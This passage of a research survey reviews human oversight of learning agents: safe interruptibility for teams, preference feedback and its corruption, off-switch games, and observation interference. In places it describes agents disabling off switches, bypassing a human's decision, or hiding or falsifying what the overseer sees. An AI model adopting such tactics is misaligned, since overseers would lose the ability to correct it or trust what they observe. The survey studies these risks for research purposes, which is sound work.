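El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each agent a signal at the end of every step that shows whether anyone in the team was interrupted. If so, each agent discards that step before updating its table, which they call pruning. In the counterexample, agent a now learns only from steps in which agent b acted freely. In those steps, its chance of reward from choosing 0 is ε/2, or 0.1, for every value of θ below 1. With pruning, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners satisfy both conditions.

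Pruning discards a lot of data. If operators try to interrupt all n agents at every step, the team keeps a fraction (1 − θ)ⁿ of its experience. This is 1 per cent for two agents with θ = 0.9, and about 0.1 per cent for ten agents with θ = 0.5. Another reviewer called the mechanism "overly strong" and asked what would change if agents could share a model of the interruptions.

It also prevents adaptation that would help the team. Suppose both agents prefer 0 and an operator has good reason to hold b at 1 for nine steps in ten. Apart from exploration, a pruned agent a keeps choosing 0, and the team earns an average of 0.1 per step. If a learned from the interruptions, it would switch to 1 and the team would earn 0.9.

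The signal must also include every interruption. In the counterexample with θ = 0.9 and only b subject to interruption, b is interrupted in about 90 of every 100 steps in which a chooses 0. If the signal misses a tenth of these interruptions, a keeps 19 steps, 10 free and 9 interrupted, and earns a reward in one of them. Its estimate for 0 is then about 0.05, half the 0.1 it would get from a complete signal. The reviewer who asked about the two definitions also pointed out that cars of different makes may not exchange such information, so on real roads there may be no signal at all.

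### How discarding data can mislead

Deleting interrupted experience to hide interruptions from a learner can create a new bias if done carelessly. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with one agent. Action b leads to an average reward of ½ on the next step. Action a leads to a state worth ⅓ on average, because from there the agent may reach either a good state or a bad one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, b is worth 0.45 and a is worth 0.30.

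Now suppose an operator interrupts whenever the agent enters the bad state, and the designers delete every interrupted episode. Every remaining episode that starts with action a ends in the good state, so a appears to lead to an average reward of ⅔ and to be worth 0.60. The agent learns to prefer a, which brings it to the bad state more often and causes more interruptions.

The pruning of El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this error because it deletes single steps. The step into the bad state comes before the interruption, so it stays in the record. Their proof requires the trigger to be set before the agents choose their actions, but a person who watches for dangerous choices sets it afterwards. If an operator in the matching game steps in only when b is about to choose 0, pruning achieves almost nothing, because it removes most of the steps in which b would have matched a. With ε = 0.2 and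 θ = 0.9, a's estimated chance of reward from 0 is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011.

Full observability matters for a similar reason. Suppose the road is sometimes icy, only Adam can see the ice, and he almost always brakes when there is any. The cars' records of fast driving then come almost entirely from dry roads, so the cars overestimate how safe it is to drive fast. Joint action learners make the same mistake, because knowing every agent's action does not reveal whether the road is icy.

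### How slowly the agents come to obey

The exploration condition becomes harder to meet as the team grows. In the worst case, operators try to interrupt every agent at every step, and some joint actions occur only if all n agents ignore the interruption and explore at the same moment. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the condition is still met if each agent explores with probability c/log t and ignores an interruption with probability c′/log t. With both constants equal to 1, an agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. Because the agents respond independently, all ten agents in a group would obey a simultaneous order to stop less than half the time. A smaller c′ makes the agents obey sooner but slows their exploration.

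The paper also gives a schedule based on the n-th root of the number of visits to a state, but this appears to be a mistake. The probability of the rarest joint actions would shrink in proportion to 1/k² after k visits, and because these terms have a finite sum, the agents would eventually stop trying those actions. Using the 2n-th root fixes this and matches Orseau and Armstrong's square root when n is 1. With this root and constants of 1, after a million visits to a state, a single agent ignores 0.1 per cent of interruptions there, each of two agents ignores 3 per cent, and each of ten ignores 50 per cent.

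El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice, since real operators rarely interrupt every agent all the time, but they ran no experiments to measure how much faster the schedules could be. The speed is a serious concern for an operator because the theorem's guarantee about learning depends on letting the agents disobey her, most often at the start, when their behaviour is least reliable.

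### Neural networks and memory

All these proofs assume lookup tables, in which an update changes only one entry. In a neural network, learning about one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest storing past experience and training more often on steps far from any interruption, but leave this to future work. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no extension of dynamic safe interruptibility to teams of agents with neural networks or partial observability.

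The closest work, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), studies what happens after an operator or a safety system hands control back to a single simulated aircraft. The aircraft must cross an area with ten moving intruders, and it detects only some of them, with delays. Its network therefore keeps a memory of earlier observations, and during an override this memory continues to store observations from a flight that the network was not controlling.

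Conrad and colleagues separated the effect of the altered memory from that of the altered position by copying the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted flight, which raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent. Erasing the memory at handback made matters worse, because it also removed useful information. One continuous override of 20 steps did more harm than four overrides of five steps each. Conrad and colleagues ran every flight once with overrides and once without, and the interrupted flight was the only one to fail in 48 per cent of pairs with the long override, compared with about 30 per cent with the four short ones.

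The networks handled overrides better when they received the action they had last proposed and a flag showing whether someone had replaced it. This signal is much like the one El Mhamdi and colleagues require. In simulation, the share of flights that failed because of an override fell from 23 per cent to between 7 and 14 per cent, depending on the design. In a small test with one human operator and 40 interrupted flights per design, it fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent.

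These results concern recovery from interruptions and do not rule out that the aircraft would learn to avoid them. Conrad and colleagues discard interrupted steps when they judge the network's proposed actions, but keep them when they train the part that estimates future reward. Those estimates therefore include the effects of interruptions, as SARSA's do. The interruptions came at random times during training, so the aircraft could not prevent them. A test of avoidance would need an operator who reacts to what the aircraft does, as Adam reacts to the car behind him.

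## The human as a judge of a team's behaviour

A judge evaluates what the agents did after they finish, whereas an operator acts while they are running. The judge could give a number that the agents add to their reward, but she often finds it easier to watch two recordings and say which is better. An algorithm can then fit a reward function to her answers, and the agents can train on it.

### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

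Let τ and τ′ be recordings of two episodes, and let R̂(τ) be the sum of the rewards that a candidate reward function gives to the steps of τ. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these sums into the probability that the judge prefers τ:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = exp R̂(τ) / [exp R̂(τ) + exp R̂(τ′)]

Suppose two agents play three rounds of the matching game. In one recording they match every time and earn 3, and in the other they match once and earn 1. Under the model, the judge prefers the better recording with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. The model assumes she sometimes prefers the worse recording, and does so more often when the two are close in quality.

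Fitting works in the opposite direction, from the judge's answers to the returns. If she prefers the first recording in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference in return is ln(88/12), or about 2. With many different recordings, the algorithm searches for the reward function that makes all her answers together most probable. The algorithm can learn only differences, because adding the same constant to both returns leaves the probability unchanged. It also can't separate the strength of a preference from the judge's consistency. A less attentive judge who preferred the better recording only 73 times in 100 would produce an estimated difference of about 1 for the same recordings.

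### One judgement, many possible causes

When a judge compares two recordings of a team, a single answer covers the behaviour of every agent. Suppose the team's return is the sum of a part due to agent a and a part due to agent b, and both agents behave differently in the two recordings. If the estimated difference in return is 2, each agent may have done better by 1, or agent a may have done better by 5 and agent b worse by 3. In the second case, training on the judge's preference may reinforce agent b's mistake. Comparisons in which only one agent's behaviour changes would distinguish the two cases.

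Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attach one label per player to each comparison. Player i's label follows the Bradley-Terry model with player i's reward function, which may depend on everyone's actions. If the players have different interests, their labels carry different information. In a team game, all the labels come from the same reward, so the extra labels reduce noise but do not show what each player contributed.

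The form of the reward model can add to the problem. In their practical algorithm, Zhang and colleagues predict a reward for each agent from the state and that agent's own action, then add up these rewards. No such sum can represent a single round of the matching game. The rewards for the two matching pairs should add up to 2 and those for the two mismatched pairs to 0, but both totals contain the same four terms: a's reward for 0, a's reward for 1, b's reward for 0 and b's reward for 1. The limitation is less severe in longer games, because the state records some of what the other agents have done.

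A comparison also does not show which step mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that their fitted rewards tended to be concentrated on a few steps, so they penalised sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty raised the average return from −21.9 to −18.9 in a game where two agents must tell each other which landmark to approach, but it made almost no difference in Overcooked.

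### Why recordings of good play are not enough

Zhang and colleagues' theory covers offline learning, in which the agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. The aim is to find a joint policy with a small Nash gap, which is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

It seems natural to show the judge recordings of players who are already at an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail however many recordings there are. Their proof uses two zero-sum games in which a wants a high number and b wants a low one. With the actions relabelled as 0 and 1, the games are:

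| Joint action | In the recordings? | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chooses 0, b chooses 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a chooses 0, b chooses 1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| a chooses 1, b chooses 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| a chooses 1, b chooses 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Game 1, agents a and b each always do better with 0, so the equilibrium is for both to choose 0. In Game 2, the equilibrium is for both to choose 1. The recordings include both equilibria, but both recorded outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games. Every comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, and the labels look the same whichever game produced them.

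No algorithm can do well in both games. Let p be the probability that its output makes a choose 0, and q the probability that it makes b choose 0. The Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in Game 1 and (p + q)/2 in Game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

The missing information is about deviations. If the judge also compared "a chooses 0, b chooses 1" with "both choose 0", a's label would favour the deviation 62 per cent of the time in Game 1 and 38 per cent of the time in Game 2. Enough such comparisons would reveal which game the players are playing.

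Zhang and colleagues call the resulting condition unilateral coverage. Let U(π) measure how much uncertainty the recordings leave about the rewards and transitions that a joint policy π would encounter, and let π* be an equilibrium. Recordings that cover only the equilibrium make U(π*) small, but unilateral coverage requires U(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) to be small for every player i and every policy πᵢ, with the other players keeping to the equilibrium.

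If the recordings meet this condition, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium, but it is too slow for practical use. It calculates an optimistic estimate of what each player could earn by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what each player earns now, then chooses the joint policy with the smallest difference between the two. The proof assumes that everyone sees the full state, that the judge's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features.

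Unilateral coverage requires far less data than recording every joint action. In a one-step game with ten agents and five actions each, it requires only the equilibrium and the 40 joint actions in which a single agent deviates from it, out of 9,765,625 joint actions. But someone must produce these deviations. For cars on a road, that means recording one car driving badly while the others drive well, which is safer to do in a simulator.

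The counterexample depends on players with opposed interests. In a fully observed team game, a central trainer can treat the team as one agent whose action is the joint action. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that recordings of an optimal policy are enough for a single agent. By the same reasoning, recordings should be enough for a team if they cover its best joint policy, but not if they cover only a poor equilibrium.

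Even so, recordings of experts alone gave very bad results in the team game Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues mixed recordings of expert teams, of teams with one less skilled member, of wholly less skilled teams, and of agents acting at random. The total number of recordings was the same in each mixture:

| Recordings | Average return in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 |
| Three quarters experts, one quarter random | 35 |
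| Half experts, one quarter with one weaker member, one quarter random | 222 |
| Equal shares of all four kinds | 239 |

Replacing a quarter of the recordings with ones in which a single agent was weaker raised the return from 35 to 222. A likely explanation is that expert recordings are almost equally good, so comparing them gives the reward model little to learn from. In the landmark game, the reward model trained only on expert recordings collapsed and gave no useful signal. The counterexample doesn't explain the higher return, because the agents share a reward.

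Variety did not help in every game. In the simplest of the four games, all mixtures did about equally well, and in a chasing game that needs precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more. A program used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate all the preferences from the true returns, so the experiments do not test how people compare teams.

### When some of the comparisons are false

The Bradley-Terry model allows for random mistakes but not for sabotage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees all the data and can change a fraction ε < 1/2 of the records in any way, including the recordings as well as the labels. The setting is otherwise that of the coverage theorem, with a linear Markov game and one Bradley-Terry label per agent for each pair of recordings.

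Nika and colleagues fit each agent's reward with a method that discards the records that agree least with the rest, and then look for the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. With n agents and m records, and leaving aside other constants, the gap is at most of the order of

n · ε + n/√m

if the data cover every direction in the space of features. The true dependence on ε is very slightly worse than linear. With unilateral coverage alone, the bound becomes

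n · √ε + n/√m

plus a term that shrinks with more computation. Reducing the share of false records from 4 per cent to 1 per cent therefore cuts the corruption term to about a quarter in the first case and only to a half in the second. Nobody knows whether the square root is unavoidable.

The full version of the first bound multiplies ε by at least e^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps this factor is more than 22,000, so the guarantee is useful only for very short episodes or almost clean data.

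Both methods must also search through all joint policies, which is infeasible for large teams. Nika and colleagues offer a faster algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In such an equilibrium, the players follow a plan that may coordinate them through a shared random signal, and no player can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the plan. This algorithm keeps the √ε dependence. The paper contains no experiments.

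This model of corruption fits a saboteur or a few careless raters better than it fits a bias that all raters share. If every judge underrates an agent that works in the background, the bias can affect every comparison involving that agent. Those comparisons may make up more than half of the data, which would leave the fit without a reliable majority.

### Written comments and the M3HF method

A judge who writes "the cook on the left should fetch the onion" gives more information than one who only picks a recording, because she names the agent and the mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, build such comments into a Multi-phase Human Feedback Markov Game:

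⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, γ, U, π_H⟩

The first six components are those of a team game. U is the set of comments the person might make, and π_H is the policy she would follow herself. It need not be optimal, but the model assumes that it is initially better than the agents' policies. Training takes place in phases, which the paper calls generations. In generation k her comment is a function of her own policy and theirs:

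u_k = f(π_H, π₁, …, πₙ)

Her comments change only the rewards for the next generation, and each agent can receive a different change.

M3HF first trains the agents on the original reward for a while. It then pauses training, records several episodes with the current policies, and shows the videos to a person, who comments on them in ordinary language. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) splits the comment into instructions for individual agents and instructions for all of them.

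The language model next turns each instruction into a reward term by filling in a template. There are templates for getting close to an object, taking a certain action, and bringing an object into a certain state. If the comment is that agent 1 should get the onion, the new term is

−(distance between agent 1 and the onion)

so the agent earns more the closer it gets. The method adds this term to agent 1's pool of reward terms, and the agent trains on a weighted sum of the whole pool.

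Later comments may be better than earlier ones, so each new comment reduces the weights of all older terms by a factor that depends on their age. The method then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For example, if the decay factor is 0.9 and the pool contains only the original reward, with weight 1, the new term enters with weight 0.5 and the old weight falls to 0.9. After rescaling, the new term has a weight of about 0.36 and the original reward about 0.64. Once the agents have trained with the new term, the method checks their score on the original reward. If the score has risen, the newest term gains a fixed amount of weight. Otherwise, it loses the same amount.

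The original reward's weight decays along with those of the other old terms. With a decay factor of 0.9 and no adjustment for performance, it would make up only about 14 per cent of the total weight after five comments. But the original reward still determines which comments remain influential. If a judge asks the cooks to stop blocking one another's way and this slows the deliveries, her comment loses weight. She can help the agents reach a higher score, but M3HF is poorly suited to teaching them something the score doesn't measure.

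The same check reintroduces the credit assignment problem, because the agents share the original reward. If one comment helps agent 1 and harms agent 2, but the shared reward still rises, both new terms gain weight.

### What the comments achieved

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF in a version of Overcooked where three agents prepare a salad in a kitchen of 7 × 7 squares, and each agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. They allowed the person at most five rounds of feedback over about 25,000 training episodes. M3HF did better than the standard methods in all three kitchen layouts and with both recipes. With the simpler recipe, it reached its best performance in fewer than five rounds.

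In the layout that divides the kitchen in two, with a three-ingredient salad, the researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Feedback only at the start | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without being assigned to agents | 45.3 |
| Comments assigned, weights not adjusted to performance | 68.7 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 |

Independent agents that trained without comments reached 27.4. In another comparison in the paper, M3HF reached 164.8 in the same kitchen after 400 of 1,000 training iterations. The paper does not explain why this is higher than 102.7. The averages come from three training runs.

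Assigning comments to agents clearly helped, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often the language model picked the right agent. Their example shows how it could pick the wrong one. In the text, the red cook is agent 1, but the printed instructions to the language model describe agent 1 as green and agent 2 as rose.

To test poor feedback, the researchers simulated comments such as one saying that the agents had made two salads and had nothing to improve, when they had coordinated badly. Agents trained with these comments performed slightly worse than agents trained without comments. This is a mild test, because empty praise contains little that the language model can turn into a reward. A confident comment that blamed the wrong cook could harm performance more.

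Wang and colleagues also give a proof that the gains from good comments add up, while the total loss from bad comments is at most a fixed amount. The proof assumes that each round of training comes close to the best policy for its reward and that the researchers can measure changes in performance exactly. The bound on the loss contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the discount factor in the experiments, so the bound can allow a loss much greater than the 200 points a correct salad earns. The proof also assumes that a bad comment does almost no harm once its weight has been reduced, but one reduction may not bring the weight to zero.

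The paper's goal is to let non-experts guide a team, but it doesn't state who wrote the comments, how many people took part or how well they knew the game. The results show that a few specific comments can help a team a great deal, but not how much this depends on who writes them.

The researchers also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can process video. It gave vague advice, such as improving coordination, and the agents gained little from it. Current models may well do better.

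### A separate judge for each agent

Another way to address the credit problem is to ask the human about one agent at a time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging a whole team overloads people, particularly when its members have different jobs. In a team battle game, for example, the judge would have to assess attackers, defenders and supporters at once. Ranking the agents against one another does not help, because there is no common standard for judging a defender and an attacker.

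Their method, MAGPIE, gives each agent its own judge, whom the paper calls a teacher. The teacher watches two recordings and says in which one her agent contributed more to the common goal. This differs from the labels of Zhang and colleagues, which show what is good for each player. MAGPIE fits a separate reward r̂ᵢ to each teacher's answers, again with the Bradley-Terry model, and trains the team on the sum:

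r̂ = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₙ

Mu and colleagues prove that a joint policy that maximises this sum is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward, under seven assumptions, several of which are common in this field. Each teacher must have stable and transitive preferences about any two recordings of equal length, and must be available to state them. A hidden reward function must explain each teacher's preferences. A true team reward must exist, and it must be bounded and a smooth function of these individual rewards.

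The remaining two assumptions are much stronger. One is that a teacher prefers a change in her agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected return. She can do this only if she has already solved the credit problem for her agent. In the matching game, a's teacher must favour 0 when b chooses 0 and 1 when b chooses 1, so she has to watch b as well. She must also allow for luck, since a better policy can produce a worse recording by chance.

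The other assumption limits the harm to teammates. If a change raises agent i's own return by 3, it may lower the others' combined return by 2 but not by 4, since a drop of 4 would reduce the sum even though the teacher approves. Mu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in cooperative settings, and their algorithm includes a term that encourages each teacher's preferences to agree with the sum.

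The rewards must also be on the same scale to be added, and comparisons do not guarantee this. Suppose agent a's teacher recognises an improvement worth one unit 95 per cent of the time, while agent b's teacher recognises an equal improvement 60 per cent of the time. The fitted difference is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, for a and ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.4, for b, so a counts about seven times as much as b. A change that helped a by one unit and harmed b by two would raise the sum of the fitted rewards by about 2.1, although the sum of the hidden rewards would fall by one. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the fitted rewards equal the hidden ones, but the paper's theorem about fitting shows only that they match up to a change of scale and a constant.

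Separate judges also have to give more answers. For ten agents and 1,000 pairs of recordings, one team judge gives 1,000 answers and separate judges give 10,000 in total, but the separate answers show which agent should change. Mu and colleagues report that MAGPIE performs about as well as training on the true reward, both in standard tests and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. However, a teacher does not have to be a person, and they recommend simple automatic rules to avoid the cost of human judges. Performance with such rules is not evidence that people can reliably judge one agent's contribution.

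### Dividing a score among language models

Teams of language models often get a single automatic score for their joint output, such as the share of tests that a program passes. A training algorithm can divide that score among the agents by estimating what the score would have been without each of them.

Suppose a planner, a coder and a tester write a program together and pass all the tests, for a score of 1. The coder alone would score 0.4, the planner and coder 0.6, and the coder and tester 0.7. Without the coder the team scores nothing. Counterfactual credit subtracts the score without an agent from the full score. The Shapley value instead imagines the agents joining the team one by one, and averages what each adds over all possible orders:

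| Agent | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Coder | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Tester | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1.70 | 1.00 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's score, but the counterfactual credits may not. If two testers find the same error, both get zero counterfactual credit for it because the team loses nothing when either one is absent, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit between them.

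The drawback is the number of versions of the team that need a score. Three agents can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. A hundred agents can form about 10³⁰, so an algorithm can only sample some of the orders. Counterfactual credit needs only one additional version per agent.

Neither method gives the agents information about how to coordinate. After a mismatch in the matching game, both agents receive the same blame, and if both then switch, they mismatch again.

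The arithmetic would work with human judgements. A judge could compare the team's real result with its result without the planner, and the Bradley-Terry formula would turn her answers into an estimate of the planner's credit. But while a test suite can score hundreds of versions with little effort, a judge would have to look at each one, probably several times because her answers are noisy.

A reward model fitted to her earlier comparisons could score the missing versions for her. To do this well, it must have learned what happens when one agent changes its behaviour and the others do not. Recordings of teams that always work well together contain no such cases, so the model's scores would be guesses about the differences that determine how credit is divided.

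## When the human sees only part of what the agents do

A judge who compares recordings can assess only what the recordings show. People who approve an agent's actions or can stop it have the same problem, which can arise from three gaps in information. Suppose an agent maintains a company's server under an administrator's supervision. The agent may have no information about a payroll run that starts in ten minutes, the administrator may not know that the agent's update has failed a test, and each may lack information about what the other has seen. If the administrator can't tell whether the agent has information about the payroll run, she can't assume the update is safe just because the agent raises no warning.

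The assistance games and the Oversight Game described earlier mostly assume that the person sees the full state. Researchers have dropped that assumption in models with one human and one agent, beginning with a single decision about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent with one possible action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, which bypasses her, for example by disabling the off switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her decision. Both players receive the same payoff:

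| | Human allows the action | Human switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts at once** | U | U |
| **Agent waits** | U | 0 |
| **Agent switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action only if U is at least zero. Suppose the agent believes that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. In general, waiting beats the agent's next best option by

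Δ = min { P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision gives the agent information about which it is.

The argument requires a competent human as well as an uncertain agent. If she chose wrongly with probability e whatever the stakes, waiting in the example would be worth 8 − 12e, and the agent would wait only if e were below one third. An agent certain that U is 10 would wait only for someone who never blocked it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

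Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly her decisions respond to U. The second is the loss the agent would expect if her corrections were random. An agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful to her, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible.

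*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the agent uses it to estimate her utilities. When she is not fully rational, the agent leaves the off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about them.

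### Avoiding the off switch for the human's benefit

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. A state is drawn at random, each player receives a private observation, and the game then proceeds as before. The human is rational, the agent can ask her without penalty, and both players still have the same goal.

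In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

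If the agent always waits, the human blocks the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best pair of policies has an average payoff of 1.75. The agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only if the code is modern, while the human makes the same decisions as before. The entire gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3. The human would have blocked it because she could not distinguish it from modern code that crashes the computer. So the agent bypasses a rational human whose goal it shares, and she is better off on average.

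The bypass can still be harmful. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. If the payoff of 3 omits something important, the agent has removed her chance to object.

If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, it is still optimal for the agent to always wait, even if neither sees the full state. If instead the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to wait. Difficulties arise when each knows something the other doesn't.

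### How more information can reduce deference

It might seem that a better-informed human would give the agent more reason to wait. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second version of the example, in which there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
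| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait for her decision. She then allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the agent should run type A code without asking and wait only when the code is type B, for an average payoff of 1.33. Always waiting would earn 1.17 in this case.

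Before the human knew the full version number, waiting protected her from the loss of 2 when type A code runs on version 1.1. Once she knows it, she allows code on version 1.1 because type B code works well there, so waiting with type A code no longer prevents that loss. Waiting also forfeits the gain of 1 from type A code on version 1.0, where she blocks everything for fear of a crash. Garber and colleagues give another example in which an agent waits less after losing information, so deliberately limiting what an agent can see may not make it more deferential either.

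A limited communication channel can have a similar effect. In the example Garber and colleagues use to prove this, always waiting turns out to do just as well as the plan they present as better, but a small change to the payoffs breaks the tie. Suppose an agent has prepared update X, Y or Z, and only the human knows which of four machines is in use. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from installing are:

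| | Update X | Update Y | Update Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1** | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| **Machine 2** | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| **Machine 3** | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| **Machine 4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent should always wait. The human then allows installation only on machine 4, and the average payoff is 30/12, or 2.5. Installing Z without asking would lower the average to 29/12.

If the agent can send one of two messages with each request, the best plan uses them to distinguish X from Y and installs Z without asking. The human allows X on machines 1 and 4 and Y on machines 2 and 4, and the average rises to 39/12, or 3.25. If the agent always waited, one message would have to cover two updates, and the best such plan would average 38/12. With three messages, the human can tell which update is pending, so always waiting is optimal again and averages 43/12.

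Garber and colleagues prove that better information and more messages never reduce the best payoff the two players can achieve together. They can change how the players achieve it, however, and when communication is limited, the best strategy may be to ask about fewer things. The effects of changing either player's information also occur when the human draws no conclusions from the fact that the agent asked. In that case, giving the human better information can even lower the payoff.

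### Observation interference

An agent can also change what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, where the human and the agent may each see only part of the state. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise. For example, a full error log is more informative than its first line.

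A helpful assistant often has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, an assistant installs software that works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, she should not run it, because the average payoff would be −0.5. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information can always achieve the best result without interfering.

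An assistant that does have private information may interfere to convey it. Suppose the human must choose from a list of versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other programs, and it can't send her messages, but it can hide versions from the list. If two of the five available versions are compatible, a random choice succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, she always succeeds.

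Hiding a version makes the list less informative about what is available. But if the human knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shortened list which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. Here, hiding a version interferes, but the assistant's policy as a whole does not. They prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. If the assistant can freely send the human everything it knows, it doesn't need interfering actions either.

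Filtering can also stop the human from using information that only she has. Emmons and colleagues study this in a game where each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one seen only by the human and the other only by the assistant. With three products, a human who always picks the product with her highest number among those shown earns 1.25 on average if the assistant hides nothing, 1.29 if it hides the product it rates lowest, and 1.25 again if it shows only the product it rates highest. In their simulations, the assistant's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information it had.

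Other interference works by exploiting the human's limits. In one case, an assistant tries to learn whether the human prefers machines with strong graphics processors or strong central processors, so that it can choose for her later. Both machines now available have strong central processors, so the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This reveals her preference only because she believes the false description and chooses whichever machine seems best for the current job.

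Another optimal pair of policies avoids this trick. In that pair, she picks the first machine to signal a preference for graphics and the second to signal the opposite, regardless of which machine suits the current job. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. If both players can send messages, she can state her preference, and the assistant has no need to mislead her.

Human error creates another incentive to withhold information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. If the human chooses the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the expected difference in value, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

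The summary helps because it makes every decision look as if 4 points were at stake, so she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time. With the manual, she makes almost no mistakes when 7 points are at stake, but chooses correctly only 73 per cent of the time when 1 point is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The result depends on a formula in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

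Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the state, even if the assistant interferes. But in practice, people rarely know an assistant's policy in such detail.

### Learning from a judge with a partial view

In those games, the assistant knows that the human has a limited view and responds as well as possible. Ordinary learning from human feedback does not account for this limit. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if a judge compares recordings as in the Bradley-Terry model but sees only part of each.

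Let τ be everything that happened in an episode, o(τ) what the judge saw of it, and G(τ) its true return. Her belief model, B(τ′ | o), gives the probability she assigns to each possible course of events τ′ after seeing o. She therefore judges the episode by its apparent return:

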